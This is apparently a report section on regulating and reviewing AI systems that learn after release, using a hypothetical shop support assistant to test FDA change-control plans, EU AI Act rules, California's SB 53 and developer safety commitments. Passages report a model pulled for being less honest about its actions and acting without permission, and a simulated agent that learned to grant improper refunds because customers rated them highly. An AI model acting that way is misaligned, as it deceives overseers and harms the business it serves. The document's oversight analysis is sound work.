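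A recent case supports testing each version. OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of alignment, meaning how closely a model's behavior matches what people want. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newer model was less honest about its own actions and more likely to act without the user's permission. A reviewer who trusted the new model because OpenAI's previous one was acceptable would have been wrong. But OpenAI's own process caught the problem, so the case also supports having a good process.

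The main argument for approving the process is that no regulator could examine the result of every change. The shop makes about 80 updates a year to its shared parts, and its customers' memories change after every session. A process approval would set out which parts may change, by how much, and after which tests. Updates within those terms would need no further permission.

A good process still lets some harmful updates through. Suppose one in ten of the 80 updates is harmful and the process stops 95% of those. An average of about 0.4 harmful updates then go live each year, which gives roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one. An outside approver who repeated the same tests on every version would catch few of these, since most harmful updates that passed the shop's tests would pass again. Version approval adds safety when the approver uses different tests or has different incentives.

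The approved process also needs its own version number. If the shop can edit its tests or raise its limits after approval, the approval no longer means much, so each change to the process should go back to the approver.

A mix of process approval and outside review of individual versions seems best for the support assistant. Process approval can cover personal notes and product knowledge, where updates are frequent and the limits are tight. New versions of the tool-use adapter, router and refusal module arrive only about seven times a quarter and can do more damage, so an outside approver could examine each one. The approver should also test a random sample of the versions that went live under process approval. This recommendation rests on argument and on practice in other industries, because no one has directly compared the two approaches for systems that learn after release.

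### What developers have committed to

Frontier developers' commitments mostly concern models that they train and then release. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training", a set of guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include tamper-proof records of what agents do and an alert system that can pause a training run automatically. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines exclude internal and external deployment, so they don't cover learning after release.

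By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sealed environments, use by employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review also covers its safeguards. Tying reviews to stage changes works if the model doesn't change between reviews. But a model that keeps learning after public release stays in the same stage however much it changes, so it needs another trigger for review.

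Another OpenAI commitment comes closer. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new connections to other software increase the risk. A long series of small updates could require a revision, but only if someone measures their combined effect against a fixed reference version.

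OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed a set capability limit, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. Such a rule would apply however the model reached the limit, including through continuous learning. OpenAI prefers to base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It would probably also miss a stored note or router setting that makes an assistant more willing to pay improper refunds, because the change is in what the system tends to do.

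Anthropic relies more on scheduled reviews. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles severe risks, required evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) records on the policy's web page that it finished one round three days late and later extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed tests of lower quality. A comprehensive rewrite in February 2026 introduced Risk Reports covering all of Anthropic's deployed models. The company planned to publish them every three to six months, according to a passage from its announcement on the website AI for Less Suffering.

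A calendar trigger suits continuous learning in that it doesn't depend on anyone declaring a new version. However, the shop's product-knowledge adapter would change 26 times in six months. Anthropic also allows updates between reports on the risks of individual models, and refined its approach to them in May, but its public list of changes includes no minimum size of change that requires an update.

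Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was the fifth version since late February. A safety case that relies on a company policy should name the policy's version, and the claims that depend on it should be reopened when a new version is issued.

### What outside reviewers need to see

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Continuous access suits a learning system better than a pre-release inspection because the evaluators are still there when the system changes.

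In October, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, as announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted text. Evaluators with less access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need approval to publish.

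Evaluators cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The restrictions are reasonable because customers expect privacy and evaluators may also work for rival companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details after internal approval when there is a strong reason. For a system like the support assistant, though, the same restrictions would hide the customers' notes and the connections between parts, so a reviewer could not reconstruct most system versions or check whether the list of interactions is complete.

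A reviewer of the support assistant would need:

- every saved version of the five parts, the harness and the monitors, including versions that the shop rejected
- the update logs, with the data each update learned from, its test results, who approved it and any exceptions
- the dependency table, and enough access to look for connections missing from it
- a test environment in which to run any combination of versions on the reviewer's own prompts, with learning on or off
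- permission to submit a deliberately bad update to a copy of the update process.

The ability to run combinations matters most, because otherwise the reviewer sees only the pairs the shop chose to test. The 12-run plan takes 12,000 responses at 1,000 prompts per run, which cost only about $360 at three cents each.

The reviewer can test customers' memories without reading them. The shop picks 300 memories at random under the reviewer's supervision, runs 500 of the reviewer's prompts on a copy of each, and returns only the scores. This costs about $4,500. If none of the 300 produces an unsafe rate above 5%, the reviewer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all customers have a memory that does, provided that the scores are accurate and the prompts resemble real use. To understand why a memory failed, the reviewer would still need to read some notes, with the customers' permission.

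The dependency table may be enough to describe the architecture at first. The reviewer needs to know that the router reads the customer's notes, but doesn't need the router's exact design. If a failure remains unexplained, the reviewer should be able to ask for more detail. Documents and conversations with staff help too. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, it received internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

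Access is of limited use if the company controls what reviewers may publish. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' publications to protect trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Both companies still choose their own evaluators. The claim tree partly solves the secrecy problem, because a reviewer can publish the status of each claim, the kind of evidence behind it and any access the company refused, without publishing model weights or customer notes.

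## What current law requires of systems that change after release

A company that changes its AI system after release may need new permission, a new assessment or a new public report. The requirements depend on what the system is for, who changed it and how. Rules for medical devices in the United States and for high-risk systems in the European Union let a company describe some changes in advance. Rules for general-purpose models depend more on how much computing power went into training. Most of these rules don't cover the appliance shop's assistant, but they could if its use changed.

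### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

A US manufacturer generally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A company that retrained its software every month could have to apply every month. In December 2022, Congress gave manufacturers an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device for FDA review. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

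FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. FDA issued the current edition in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, although the statute behind it is. A plan has three parts:

- a description of each planned change, its expected effect on performance and how often it will happen
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing it, with pass marks fixed in advance
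- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The FDA recommends including only a limited number of changes in the plan, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer should test on data not used in training, generally from different hospitals or clinics. It should compare the changed device with both the original and the most recent version. Like the shop's reference version, the comparison with the original is meant to catch gradual decline. If a change fails its test and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it must record the failure and keep the change out of the device.

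One hypothetical example in the guidance is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that the software's ability to detect instability stays within a fixed margin of the original's. A retrained model that meets this condition can go into use without a new submission. In a second version, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer must make a new submission before claiming this ability, because the plan covered only detection.

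The manufacturer will also likely need a new submission if it makes a listed change in a way the plan doesn't allow, or changes the plan itself. A departure from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, which can lead to seizure or a court order.

### Automatic, local and combined changes

A plan can include automatic updates, which software puts into effect without human review. The FDA promises only to consider such plans. It notes that they add complexity, suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what the software may change, and encourages them to discuss the plan before applying. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) confirms that the August 2025 edition still covers automatic updates and updates that differ between sites or patients.

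For local updates, the manufacturer should explain which local conditions justify a different version, and the labelling should describe the version each site has. Another example in the guidance is software that recommends ventilator settings. Its manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular condition and releases the new version only at the sites where it applies. The manufacturer doesn't need a new submission if it follows the plan. But it does need one if it has to judge the model's answers against a different standard from the plan's, even though the plan listed the change.

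The guidance comes close to the four-cell test when a plan contains two changes. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should test each change alone against the original device, explain how one change affects the other, and assess the effect of both together. With five changes, testing the original, each change alone and all five together would cover seven of the 32 combinations. The guidance sets no method for choosing which of the other 25 to test, so a manufacturer could miss two changes that cause harm together only when the other three parts are unchanged.

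The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will prevent the retraining of one part from affecting others, how it will avoid bias when reusing test data, and whether it has criteria for rolling an update back. These are questions for manufacturers to consider, and not all apply to every device.

Another rule limits drift from one product to the next. Many US devices reach the market after their manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before those changes. The changed version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. The earlier version therefore acts as a reference version, and small changes that the FDA has not individually reviewed can't become the new standard by default.

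Few companies seem to use these plans. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues examined AI devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most manufacturers had no such plan. The researchers called this a "missed opportunity" to improve performance. Low use also leaves regulators elsewhere with little experience to draw on when judging whether advance approval stops harmful updates.

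The approach is nevertheless spreading. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that an international forum of device regulators has published guidance meant to bring countries' software rules closer together.

The change control plan fits generative AI less easily, because a device may depend on a language model that another company controls. The plan binds the device's manufacturer but gives it no power over the supplier's updates. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such devices and asked for comments. The paper addresses this gap but sets no policy. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA paper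 raises the possibility that manufacturers would have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

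Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out this check itself. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), a change after release is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. An unplanned update that does neither needs no new assessment, but the provider may have to test the system to confirm this.

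Article 43(4) also covers systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to meet the Act's requirements.

A provider of a learning system can describe the learning process in advance but usually can't describe its result. Suppose a lender's assistant has an adapter that retrains every week. The provider could document the data source, the maximum distance from the reference version and the minimum accuracy for each group of applicants, but not what the adapter will have learned by March. The reference to "performance" in Article 43(4) suggests that changes within such limits can count as predetermined, but the Act doesn't specify how tight the limits must be.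 It requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying the rules on substantial modification.

A high-risk system already on the market when the Act's duties begin generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. A recital, one of the explanatory notes before the Act's articles, treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But a provider that never had to do a conformity assessment can't have planned the system's learning in one. Read literally, the definition of substantial modification would then cover any later learning that affects compliance, even if the provider had planned it carefully.

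Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any feedback loops that remain. A credit assistant that learned only from the loans it had approved would be a clear case, because it would have no data on which rejected applicants would have repaid. It is less clear whether the article covers the simulated service agent that learned to grant refunds because customers rated them highly. That agent had a feedback loop, but its error was granting refunds too readily, and the Act doesn't define "biased".

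These duties can pass to another company. Under Article 25, a business that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. A lender that bought an assistant and began retraining it outside the supplier's documented plan could therefore take on the supplier's duties. Their contract should state which updates the supplier has planned and who keeps the evidence.

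### General-purpose models and the one-third threshold

Since August 2025, the AI Act has imposed separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain when an update creates a new model or a new provider. If the original provider, or someone acting for it, continues to develop a model, the Commission treats the result as the same model throughout its lifecycle. The provider must keep the model's documentation up to date but does not have to repeat the compliance process after an incremental update.

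A different company that modifies the model becomes a provider if its training for the modification used more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, and one third of 10²³ for any other model.

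A rough calculation shows how far a weekly adapter update falls below this limit. Training compute is approximately

6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Suppose the shop's base model has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the limit is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. If the shop trains an adapter on a million tokens a week, each update takes at most about 4.8 × 10¹⁶ operations. Even if all the updates counted together, the shop would take about 96,000 years to reach the limit. With the fallback threshold, a third of 10²³, it would take about 13,000 years.

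The threshold is easy to apply and spares thousands of small businesses regulatory paperwork. But it is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Kim and colleagues made an open model far less safe by fine-tuning it with a tiny fraction of its original training compute. A company could also exceed the threshold by teaching a model several new languages without making it more dangerous.

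The Commission's Joint Research Centre has proposed judging a modified model by how far its behaviour differs from the original's. This would catch a small update with large effects, and it fits the practice of comparing each version with a fixed reference. But someone has to choose which behaviours to test and how large a difference makes a model new. A company would also have to run the tests to find out whether the duties applied, whereas it can usually estimate training compute from its own records. The proposal has no legal force, so the compute threshold remains the working rule.

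The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to help show compliance, does cover changes in behaviour. Under its safety chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation, such as further training that changed the model's capabilities or access to new tools. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must update the report before the change reaches the market. For their most capable models, signatories also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

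The Code therefore covers a long series of small updates better than the compute threshold does. The Code is harder to apply when a model learns from its users, because no one makes a deliberate change on a particular day. The developer might treat turning on learning as the deliberate change and analyse the whole range of later behaviour at that point. Otherwise, the developer would have to wait until monitoring gave it reason to doubt the earlier report.

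### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes operations the developer uses for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so a model can cross the threshold after its first training run. A company that only fine-tunes another developer's frontier model is not covered unless it uses that much computing power itself.

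A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. An incremental update can therefore require a new report even if it doesn't count as a new model. The statute doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

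This lets developers choose a measure that suits their models, but they can also choose one that few updates will meet. Measuring every update against the last version that had a report would at least keep gradual drift from going unreported. Voluntary commitments, such as scheduled risk reports, may fill some of the gap.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as amended, largely follows California's approach. A developer covered by Illinois's frontier law should also check whether later training counts towards any compute threshold and who decides that a modification is substantial.

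The compute total in California's law covers modifications that "the developer applies". If a model learns from users by updating itself on a customer's own computer, it is unclear whether the developer or the customer has applied that update.

### A weekly adapter update and a customer's memory

The shop's assistant has neither a medical purpose nor one of the AI Act's high-risk uses, so the table covers hypothetical uses of the same design in other settings.

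| Rule and setting | Weekly adapter update | New note in one customer's or patient's memory |
|---|---|---|
| FDA plan, if the assistant recommends treatment settings | No new submission if the plan lists the retraining and the update passes its tests | Possible as an automatic local change, but unclear how a plan could specify free text |
| AI Act, if the assistant assesses creditworthiness | No new assessment if the provider planned the change or it leaves compliance and purpose unaffected. Unclear how precise the plan must be | Unclear whether the note changes the system or is only data for it |
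| EU compute threshold, if the shop adapts a general-purpose model | Far below one third | No training compute, so no effect |
| California's SB 53, if a frontier developer runs the assistant | New report only if the update makes a "substantially modified version" | Probably no new report for one note. Unclear for months of accumulated notes |

The adapter is the easier case because it has saved versions and a release manager who approves each one. Under the FDA's guidance, it would be a manual update that is the same for everyone, which is the kind a manufacturer can most easily describe and test. It may not count as continual learning, since Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude a provider's new releases from their definition because they lack continuous, automatic adaptation. This makes little difference under the AI Act, because a change that the provider planned in the first assessment does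 not count as a substantial modification.

Memory is harder to classify because ordinary software also stores facts about customers. Nobody treats a new address as a modification, and a note that says "prefers email" seems much the same. But the note "late returns are fine" changed both the router's settings and the outcome of a refund request. In a credit assistant, a similar note could change whether someone got a loan. The researchers disagree about whether memory counts as continual learning, and a similar question arises in law. The provider has to assess the system only once if memory is just data, but has to show that it planned for such notes if each one changes the system.

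A cautious provider would treat memory as a planned change. Its documentation would state what the assistant may write, how many notes it may keep and which it must reject, and would include tests with difficult combinations of notes. This would satisfy either interpretation better than leaving memory out of the assessment, though a regulator might still reject it.

Data protection law applies more clearly to memory. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a customer can ask to see notes about them and, in many circumstances, have them deleted. Deleting a text note is simple, but if the tool-use adapter has already trained on the conversation the note came from, the shop may also have to work out whether personal data remains in the adapter's weights.

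### Whether rules about models can cope with learning

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, published on the legal website Lawfare, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that some AI regulation treats a model as a finished product. Such regulation uses training compute as a proxy for a model's abilities and relies on audits done before release. Both methods become less reliable if models gain abilities through use. There could eventually be at least as many models as users, which Wilf-Townsend thinks might end model-based regulation.

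Learning after release could also separate knowledge of a model from control over it. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer makes a model that doesn't discriminate by race, and a software company adapts it for insurers. An insurance agent then uses the product for months and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent probably couldn't have recognised the change, and the developer, which has the expertise, no longer controls what the model learns. Rules on the developer's conduct during training could therefore also fail to address the problem, even if they regulate the company instead of its models.

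Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Position* that model-based rules become less effective as more progress comes from outside the base model. A system can improve by spending more computing power on each answer, having better tools and software around it, or gaining access to restricted data, and a threshold based on the original training run would not account for any of these gains. They cite a model with 4 billion weights that performed about as well as much larger reasoning models after it generated many answers and combined them, and research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute.

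The paper lists continual learning as a future problem and suggests monitoring after release, but adds that much depends on how the learning works. Nine of its 11 authors work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in how regulators divide responsibility between model developers and the companies that build on their models. The paper recommends adding rules for systems, organisations, AI agents and cloud providers, and doesn't propose releasing developers from their duties.

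Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model remains the best place to regulate because it still limits what any addition can achieve. They agree that the base model matters, but expect better additions to let more people reach dangerous capabilities even if the most advanced systems stay ahead. Another objection is that the alternatives are impractical, because rules for organisations can become box-ticking, there are too many downstream companies to supervise easily, and monitoring cloud customers raises privacy problems. They concede these difficulties but argue for preparing now, before model-based rules have clearly failed. Their evidence is mostly about what systems can do, so it is less relevant to an assistant that becomes more willing to make improper refunds.

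The main reply to both papers is that much existing law doesn't depend on a model staying the same. A shop that misleads a customer is responsible whichever version of its assistant wrote the message. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about claiming a reduced fare, and it didn't need to know when the chatbot was last updated. Goemans and colleagues themselves note that product liability, consumer protection, data protection and sector rules often apply to companies that build systems on top of models.

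The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member countries had until 9 December 2026 to adopt, treats software as a product. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider how its ability to keep learning affects it. The directive covers harms such as injury and damaged property, but not money lost through a wrongly refused refund. It could apply if an assistant learned to give dangerous advice about a microwave oven, although a court would have to decide whether the fault lay in the software or only in the information it supplied.

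Rules about process also weaken the claim that regulation assumes fixed models. Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might control how developers allow their models to change. The FDA's change control plans already do this for medical devices, and Article 43(4) will do something similar for high-risk systems. Even California's law, his example of the model-based approach, counts later training by the developer and requires reports on substantially modified versions.

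The reply is strongest for narrow products and ordinary harms. A manufacturer can set a pass mark for an intensive care alarm because the alarm's purpose is clear. A general-purpose assistant has no fixed list of tasks, so a plan for its learning would have to leave much more unspecified. Liability also mostly applies after harm has occurred, and it depends on the injured person being able to prove what happened and the responsible party being able to pay. Wilf-Townsend points out that users who deliberately make a model dangerous may be hard to find or have too little money to pay damages.

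Continuous monitoring could detect dangerous changes earlier, but watching each person's copy would raise the privacy problems that reviewers of the shop's customer memories already face. How practical monitoring is will depend partly on where the copies learn. A developer that hosts every copy can limit, test and pause learning, so a regulator can require it to follow a plan. If the copies learn on customers' computers, the developer may control only the learning rule it shipped, and regulators would have to set requirements before release.
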